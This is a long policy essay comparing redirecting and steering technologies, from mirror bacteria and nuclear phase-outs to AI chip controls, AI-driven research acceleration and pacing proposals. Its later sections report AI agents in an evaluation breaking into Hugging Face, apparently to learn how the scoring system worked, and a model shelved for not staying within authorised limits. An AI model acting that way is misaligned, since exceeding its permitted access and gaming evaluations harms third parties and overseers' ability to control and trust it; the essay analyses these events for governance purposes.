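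Mirror-image bacteria are a current test of whether a technology can be redirected. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror version, and the viruses that limit natural bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

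Now is about as good a time to redirect research on mirror bacteria as anyone could expect. No factories or customers depend on the bacteria, and chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living cell. Delay would therefore sacrifice little compared with the possible harm. It is hard to decide where to limit the research, though, because some components that would help to build a mirror cell also have ordinary research uses. If the limit is too close to the finished cell, someone who has reached it may be able to build the cell quickly. A single laboratory that broke the rule might also cause all of the harm, which a single CFC producer could not.

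### What replaced nuclear power

American electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition, but cancellations had begun earlier, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Politics, economics and fear all worked against new reactors, so it is hard to say how deliberate the outcome was.

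Germany's exit from nuclear power was more deliberate. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government closed eight reactors almost immediately, and the last three shut down in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity in the first years. It puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. People can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether the policy was wrong, because they value a small chance of a severe accident differently. But the estimate does show that Germany stopped one technology without controlling what replaced it. China kept building reactors, so the world as a whole did not abandon nuclear power.

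### What lists of restraint can show

Five cases chosen because they are famous can't show how often redirection works. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers many more, including radiological weapons that spread "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, weather warfare and an early Soviet internet. It also includes between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or started, most of which they abandoned. Maas describes a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation.

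AI Impacts, a research group, studies what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its co-founder Katja Grace lists several in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including geoengineering and various kinds of genetic research. American regulators also barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. The strep A example is a useful warning that being able to hold back a technology doesn't mean people should.

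Maas argues that restraint is more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons countries built better than the ones they abandoned. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This has sometimes made forecasts too pessimistic. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, but only five did.

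The lists also have the opposite bias. They collect cases of successful restraint, so they leave out failed attempts. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. Without a count of the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate from the 160 cases. The rate would be 80% if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies, but 8% if they had tried to hold back 2,000.

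Many entries aren't evidence of restraint. Maas includes the decline of early electric cars, which he attributes partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' short range and heavy batteries explain it at least as well. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous to their own crews. The informative cases are those in which people could have built a tempting technology and decided against it. Sweden, which had the scientists and the reactors for nuclear weapons but decided not to build them, is a better example than most.

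According to Maas, countries and companies found it easier to stop developing a technology when development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way, and when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He is cautious about AI because he finds these features absent or weaker there.

### Redirecting by incentive

A government can also redirect a technology without banning anything, by changing what is profitable to invent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) models an economy with a dirty technology and a clean one, where researchers work on whichever is more profitable. If users can easily replace one with the other, the more advanced technology has the larger market and attracts more research, so an early lead grows, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

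Let A_c and A_d be the quality of the clean and dirty technologies. If discoveries are equally hard to make in both, and leaving out a small term, the ratio of the two rewards is

clean reward / dirty reward = (A_c/A_d)^k, where k = (1 − α)(ε − 1)

Here ε measures how easily users can swap one technology for the other, and α is the share of income that goes to machines. With ε = 3 and α = 1/3, k is 4/3. Suppose the dirty technology is now 1.5 times as good as the clean one, and only the technology that researchers work on improves, by 2% a year. The next table shows what happens if the government delays a subsidy that moves all research to the clean technology.

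| Subsidy starts | Dirty technology's lead | Subsidy multiplies clean reward at first by at least | Years of subsidy needed | Clean catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.5 times | 1.7 | 20 | 20 years |
| In 10 years | 1.8 times | 2.2 | 30 | 40 years |
| In 20 years | 2.2 times | 2.9 | 40 | 60 years |

Each year of delay postpones the switch by two years, because the dirty technology advances for another year and the clean one then needs a year to make up the difference. Delay also means the subsidy has to be larger. The subsidy can end once the clean technology has caught up, because researchers then prefer it without help. If the two technologies are poor substitutes, though, the government has to keep intervening. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining the research subsidy with a tax on pollution, because a tax used both to cut pollution and to redirect research would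 have to be unnecessarily high.

Evidence from cars supports the main mechanism. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed the patents of several thousand firms and inventors in 80 countries. They compared firms by the fuel prices, including tax, in the markets where they operated. A 10% higher price went with about 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer on petrol and diesel engines. Firms were also more likely to invent clean technologies if they had done so before or if their inventors worked near others in that field. The same was true of dirty technologies.

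These effects are large but don't transform an industry at once. If a firm files 10 clean and 90 dirty patents a year, a 40% rise in fuel prices would change that to about 14 and 74, so most of its new patents would still be for combustion engines. The shift builds up as each year's patents influence the next year's. In the paper's simulations, a price rise of about 40% in 2005 would have let clean knowledge overtake dirty knowledge in around fifteen years. However, patents measure invention and don't show how many people would buy the cleaner cars.

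Changing prices partly avoids the objection that officials can't predict which invention will succeed. A fuel tax requires them to know that burning petrol does harm, but leaves companies to choose between batteries, hydrogen and better engines. But this only works when officials can measure and tax the harm. Nobody could set a sensible price on each laboratory's contribution to the chance of a plague caused by mirror-image bacteria.

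### Speeding up the protective technology

*Differential development* usually means speeding up the technologies that protect people. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Drivers would then have had it from the start instead of waiting decades.

Dafoe thinks the idea is important but hard to apply, because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict the consequences of each. Investors look hard for the next workable technology, so an official is unlikely to find one that they have overlooked. And if companies would soon have developed the protection anyway, public funding only makes it arrive sooner. Dafoe discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop it, but it also made chatbots much better products, so he suggests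 that without those researchers, companies might have developed it about two years later. He still favours investing in safety, particularly in problems that companies won't have a commercial reason to solve in time.

Research on a defence helps to the extent that it shortens the time between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the defence. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 2033 and a defence against it in 2036, which leaves three years of exposure. Research that brings the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year. If the same research also brings the dangerous capability forward by one year, the exposure is two years. If it brings the capability forward by two years, the exposure remains three years.

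The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to apply this approach to AI. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that how much harm a capability does could depend on whether its offensive or defensive use comes first. They think the order can change because AI advances unevenly, fastest where training data is plentiful and people can quickly check results. A government could therefore bring a particular application forward by opening a scientific dataset.

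Fist and colleagues recommend different strategies for different dangers. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers, and defenders can often install a repair quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity. Some biological threats favour the attacker because vaccines and air disinfection take much longer to deploy than a fast pandemic takes to spread. For these, they would also restrict access to some capabilities, for instance by having companies that make DNA screen their orders and customers. They would therefore redirect a few dangerous uses and steer the rest.

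Starting early isn't always best. Fist and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using mathematical proof to check all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI might suddenly make it affordable. They would wait to do the checking, and meanwhile prepare for a rapid change of course by measuring how well AI does it and fixing the slow procurement rules that would delay its use.

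They also complain that differential development, as originally conceived, concentrates on new risks and neglects what people lose when progress stalls. They cite a list of medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A restriction on AI that delayed all of these by a year would lead to that many deaths. But a restriction on designing viruses might delay none of them, so the figure supports keeping restrictions narrow more than it supports opposing them in general.

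### Which strategy suits which problem?

Redirecting is more attractive when the harm is irreversible and corrections come late, because steering depends on surviving mistakes and fixing them in time. Redirecting is more likely to work when few actors have to agree and they have an alternative to use or sell. Steering is better when people don't know which direction is right and can correct their errors.

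An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the present path will cause a large loss with probability 0.2 unless people correct it in time. An attempt to redirect costs 5 and succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, there is a probability m that the replacement has serious faults of its own, which cost another 30. If it fails, the original danger remains. The expected cost of redirecting is then

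5 + 30sm + 0.2(1 − s) × loss

and the expected cost of steering is 0.2(1 − c) × loss, where c is the chance that people correct the path in time. The last two columns give the value of c below which redirecting is cheaper.

| Situation | s | m | Redirect if c is below, for a loss of 100 | Redirect if c is below, for a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors, well-tested substitute | 95% | 10% | 56% | 91% |
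| Many actors, well-tested substitute | 40% | 10% | 9% | 37% |
| Few actors, unfamiliar substitute | 95% | 50% | Never | 85% |

With the smaller loss, redirecting makes sense only in the first situation, unless steering is nearly hopeless. A larger loss makes people more willing to risk a bad substitute, but this doesn't help much if they can't get everyone to agree. CFCs were close to the first row, and mirror-image bacteria may be too, though with a much larger possible loss.

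The number of actors matters most when one of them can cause the whole harm. If each actor has a 98% chance of complying with a ban, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% for five actors and 36% for fifty. With CFCs, by contrast, one defector in fifty would have caused perhaps a fiftieth of the damage. A government planning a ban should therefore ask whether it would still reduce the harm if some actors broke it.

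Redirecting a technology can make it harder to steer later. A country that gives up nuclear power can't easily return to it once its reactor engineers have retired, and a ban may push work into secrecy, as it did with Soviet biological weapons. But a narrow ban can protect the ability to steer. If biologists avoid making mirror-image bacteria, they can keep studying mirror molecules and revise the rules as they learn. Revising the rules would be of little use after the bacteria had been released.

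Steering may make redirection possible. In 1985, governments couldn't yet agree on limits to protect the ozone layer, but they signed a convention on research and monitoring. When they later wanted a treaty to set limits, they already had shared scientific assessments and a forum for negotiation. They went on to tighten that treaty in response to the assessments.

Successful steering can also remove the demand for more drastic change. Catalytic converters made petrol cars much cleaner from the 1970s on, which saved lives but also weakened one of the best arguments for replacing the engine. Every improvement to petrol cars raised the standard an electric car had to meet. A government that may want to change course later therefore needs to fund the alternative while the existing technology seems to be getting better.

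## Which windows are claimed for AI, and on what evidence?

People who want to influence AI disagree about how much time they have. Some expect to lose most of their leverage within a year or two, when AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Others think the important decisions will come gradually over decades. The most commonly claimed windows involve the supply of chips, the automation of AI research, agreements that rivals can make only before they know who will win, and the public's growing dependence on AI.

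### What can people leave to later AI?

One argument for waiting is that better AI may soon do the work. A chemist who spends five years screening possible drugs by hand will have achieved little if an AI system can screen them all in the sixth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this argument to a long list of problems. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments would then have to make a rapid series of decisions, many of them hard to reverse, about new weapons, seizures of power, resources in space and the legal status of digital minds.

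MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for a superintelligent AI to solve, provided it is well aligned. They include drug discovery and, for the most part, nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. A sceptic could extend this to every problem and argue that only *alignment*, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, needs attention now, because no other preparation will matter if a superintelligent AI is badly aligned. But some dangers come before the AI that could manage them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever AI came later. Some opportunities also close before more capable AI can help. Early work can also determine who has access to good AI advice and whether officials trust it enough to use it.

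Whether to wait for AI before starting a task depends largely on how much of the task AI can speed up. Superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but it couldn't bring forward an election or make rival governments trust each other. Suppose that useful AI arrives in three years and makes people ten times faster at any work it can help with. Suppose also that finding a drug takes six years at today's speed, and that AI can help with 90% of the work. Someone who waits for the AI and then starts will finish after about 4.1 years, sooner than someone who starts now and works without it. If negotiating a treaty also takes six years, but AI can help with only a third of the work, governments that wait will finish after 7.2 years. They should start now, and can still use AI when it arrives.

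The argument for acting before problems appear is strongest if an intelligence explosion is near. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on trends from early 2025, when they estimated that total AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year and human research effort about 4%. If AI speeds up research only slightly, people lose less by dealing with problems as they appear.

### Control over chips

Very few companies can make the chips used to train the most capable models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features. A few governments can therefore restrict how much computing power a rival buys, as the United States has done to China since October 2022. This window will close when China can make comparable chips in comparable numbers, or when developers need far fewer chips.

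Supporters of these export controls hope to gain time. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that well-enforced controls could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China. Democracies could then use part of that lead to learn how AI models work before building much more powerful ones.

The size of the lead limits how much time this plan can gain. If a country that is one year ahead slows to half speed while its rival carries on as before, the rival catches up after two years. The leader has done one year's work in that time, so it has gained one extra year. If the leader slows to 90% instead, the rival needs ten years to catch up, but the leader still gains only one. The gain is smaller if the rival can copy the leader's work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also asked in September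 2026 for better protection against model theft and against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to build its own industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. Huawei had already surprised American officials in 2023 with a phone that contained an advanced Chinese-made chip. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Huang wants to sell chips in China and Amodei competes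 with Chinese developers.

Both could be right about different years. Suppose that without controls a rival would have 100 units of computing power today and double it every year. Controls cut today's amount to 40, but the rival's own industry then grows fast enough to multiply that by 2.5 every year. For about four years, the rival has less computing power than it would have had without controls, and after that it has more. Such controls would help if the critical decisions about AI come within that time and backfire if they come later.

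American policy reflects this disagreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips but has allowed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, while opponents think the sales give away America's lead.

### The period before AI does most AI research

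In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. This could reduce people's leverage. Development might speed up so much that every response comes too late, and AI researchers would lose their bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but this can work only while employers need them.

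The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying how AI is changing research at Anthropic. Its main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and thought AI was responsible for most of it. People still controlled the research. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

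Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, but without those details the public has to trust METR's judgement.

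The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at publicly available models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. A regulator that tests products just before they go on sale would therefore learn about such an acceleration late.

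Employees told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People can be poor judges of this. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually slowed them down by 19%. Even if the new figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that research as a whole moves 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by a factor of

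1/(1 − f + f/12)

This equals 1.9 when f is about 52%. At that share, even infinitely fast AI would raise the factor only to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. The development to look for is AI also taking over the other half of the work, which might include choosing the experiments that deserve scarce computing power, because research would speed up much more only if that happened.

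MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of AI researchers' labour. This would be a triggered commitment like those companies already make, and it would need a reliable measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

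### Agreements before anyone knows who will win

The United States and China might both promise today to share the benefits of superintelligence, because neither can be sure of building it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. A country that had already built superintelligence first would no longer have this reason to share.

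How long this window stays open depends on what each side believes about its chances of winning. Suppose each country values a share of the total resources at its square root, so that extra resources matter less the more it already has. A country with an 80% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, since √0.64 = 0.8. Its rival, with a 20% chance, would accept anything above 4%, so they could agree on any split that gives the leader between 64% and 96%. But if both countries believe they have an 80% chance, each demands at least 64% and no deal is possible, so overconfidence could close the window long before anyone builds superintelligence.

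The promise would be harder to keep than to make, because a country with superintelligence could probably break any treaty it had signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a binding agreement is possible in principle.

Their argument for setting precedents early rests on more ordinary evidence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change. In 2025 they expected governments to reach major new space agreements by about 2027. Countries are also setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. But a treaty can survive while countries reinterpret it. The 1967 treaty forbids national claims to the Moon and other celestial bodies, yet since 2015 American law has let companies own whatever they mine there.

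Early rules can also be bad ones, for the reasons Collingridge gave. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or that nobody will do so without wide approval. This partly avoids the problem because it would postpone the decision until people understood it better.

### Public dependence on AI

Widespread dependence on AI could make restrictions politically impossible, as in one of Kokotajlo's examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a gradual version, in which people voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems. Each handover might look sensible by itself, but people end up with little control.

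Italy provides a small test of dependence on ChatGPT, which was unavailable there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the ban rose at the same time. Dependence seems to have been shallow, but ChatGPT was only four months old.

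Users have also delayed the withdrawal of a model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then quickly restored it for paying customers because many had grown attached to it and complained. The company retired the model from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026. Neither case shows what would happen in an organisation that had redesigned its work around AI, and there is little evidence yet about how many organisations have done this.

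### Adapt, halt or slow down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will spread fast enough to create such urgent deadlines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and think the last two can go no faster than people and organisations can change. After the first power stations opened, American factories took nearly 40 years to get much of the benefit of electric motors, partly because their owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

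If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to correct most mistakes. Governments should then concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, for instance by strengthening cybersecurity against attackers whether or not they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because doing so concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

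Critics pointed out that chatbots had spread faster than almost any earlier product. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that trying a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a business around one, and that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence soon. Both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

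Slow adoption offers little protection against accidents during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an evaluation, so the break-in did not depend on any factory or hospital adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a security failure and their essay recommends ordinary remedies, such as giving each program access only to what it needs.

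Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt, so they want a worldwide halt. A draft treaty by MIRI researchers would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

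Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would allow more. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he objects to AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would limit training to 10²⁷ operations and encourage developers to build less autonomous tools.

Both proposals depend on the chip window. Inspectors can count large clusters of specialised chips, but they couldn't inspect every computer if ordinary ones were enough. Like the EU's threshold, both limits would also loosen over time. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, the limits would loosen about tenfold in two years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research on better methods, which would be harder to police.

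In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks how much each reason matters. He argues that if the first is decisive, Amodei should support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would oppose even that, Mowshowitz thinks he needs a much better argument that developers can make AI safe.

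### Amodei's move from steering to pacing

In April 2025 Amodei called the progress of AI "inexorable". He wrote that people could not stop it but could steer it by choosing the order in which they build things, what they use AI for and how they release it. He wanted researchers to understand the inner workings of AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He asked governments only for light disclosure rules and chip controls. But he already hoped that democracies would use their lead to slow down before the most dangerous stage, so he has changed his mind less than the titles of his later essays suggest.

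By the time he wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO had become impatient with legislators, whom he compared to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also argued in the essay that governments should have the authority to intervene when companies deploy very risky systems.

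In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face intrusion had also alarmed him, and he worried that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

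He still thinks the pause many people proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In terms of the leverage model, he believes people now learn fast enough for extra time to be worthwhile. His view is reasonable for laboratory research, but less so for laws and inspectorates, which take years to set up, so governments could have used extra time in 2023 to learn to steer.

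Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and finally governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Training would continue throughout. The plan steers AI by changing how fast it develops and does not specify where that development should lead.

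Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, outlines a law that might, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

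METR's report can be used to estimate roughly how much such waits would slow progress. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every 45 days. If Anthropic's own 14-day wait stopped all work on the next model each time, the cycle would lengthen to 59 days. Progress would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4 times its earlier pace, which would cancel at most about half of the past year's acceleration. The proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce the pace to between 0.6 and 0.8 times, which could more than cancel the acceleration. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

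Others mean something weaker by pacing. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow recursive self-improvement, because METR found that unreleased models are driving the acceleration.

Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for doubt. The company went public in November and released two new frontier models that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the writer Alberto Romero reports that some readers took the September essay for marketing and others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone if that means falling far behind.

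### Did the Hugging Face intrusion open a window?

The intrusion happened in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage "minimal".

Companies responded first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Employees also pressed their companies. Romero credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher,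 with making worries about AI safety mainstream, and Actualno reports that some AI developers want companies to stop releasing their newest models.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but governments were much less enthusiastic. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The U.S. and Chinese governments still agreed in September to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They were due to meet again by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

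A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The table groups the main measures by legal force and by whether they began before the intrusion.

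| Measure | Force | Relation to the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Earlier |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Earlier, as the governor signed it in December 2025 |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Company's own decision | Response |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, from October | Company's promise | Partly a response |
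| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreement to talk | Later, though the two countries had held AI talks in 2024 |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | Later |
| METR's study of Anthropic, November | Voluntary | Planning began earlier in the year, before the September essay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay, November | Company's own decision | Later |

The only binding measures in the table are the two state laws, and both came before the intrusion. They require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's amendments to its AI Act took effect two weeks after the intrusion, but legislators had been working on them since the previous November. Binding rules can also achieve less than they appear to. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its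 own policy.

Some of the voluntary measures have had more effect than others. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, although Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of what the company promised. The U.S.-China agreement is vaguer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which commit them to exchanging views but not to limiting anything.

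Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November. The American Treasury secretary said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

By early December, the intrusion had changed how some companies worked but had not led to a new federal law. This is only weak evidence against the idea that incidents open windows. Congress took 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and it moved faster on thalidomide because a bill was ready. The AI intrusion injured nobody, Amodei published his outline of a law more than four months later, and the president opposes regulation. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was prominent but the policy and politics streams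 were not ready.

It is also unclear how much of the response was due to the intrusion. Coxon's resignation and the signs of faster progress would probably have put pressure on companies anyway. OpenAI's pause in August is the clearest effect, because it came soon after the intrusion and concerned the kind of training involved in such risks. By contrast, the White House accord could help close the window if legislators conclude from it that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

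Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. According to Punto Informatico, this makes a federal law more likely, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, which would require many Republican votes. What Republican legislators do in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of an open window than further promises from companies.

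## Which governance interventions should come first?

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have more AI proposals than it has time to pass, so it will have to decide which to take first. The order should depend on how much value each measure would lose by waiting, and the most valuable measure isn't always the right one to start with. Suppose a government can start only one project this year and another next year. A research programme is worth 100 and loses 5% of its value if it starts a year late. A record of AI accidents is worth 40 but loses half its value if it starts a year late, because nobody can go back and record this year's accidents. Starting with the record gives a total value of 40 + 95 = 135, while starting with the research gives 100 + 20 = 120.

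### What loses by waiting, and what gains

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about reducing existential risks such as human extinction. Only one of his five factors, which he calls *nearsightedness*, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on AI safety might later learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway.

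The other four favour starting early:

- *Course setting* means working out whether a large effort is heading in the right direction. A correction is worth more if it comes before people have spent years going the wrong way.
- *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A student benefits from a degree for longer by taking it at the start of a career.
- *Growth* means using effort now to have more of it later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
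- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this factor.

Ord guessed that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He called both figures plausible but measured neither. Money, political influence and trained people are least affected by the difficulty of foreseeing what will be needed, because they can be used on whatever turns out to matter. Ord therefore wanted much of the early work to go into learning to steer.

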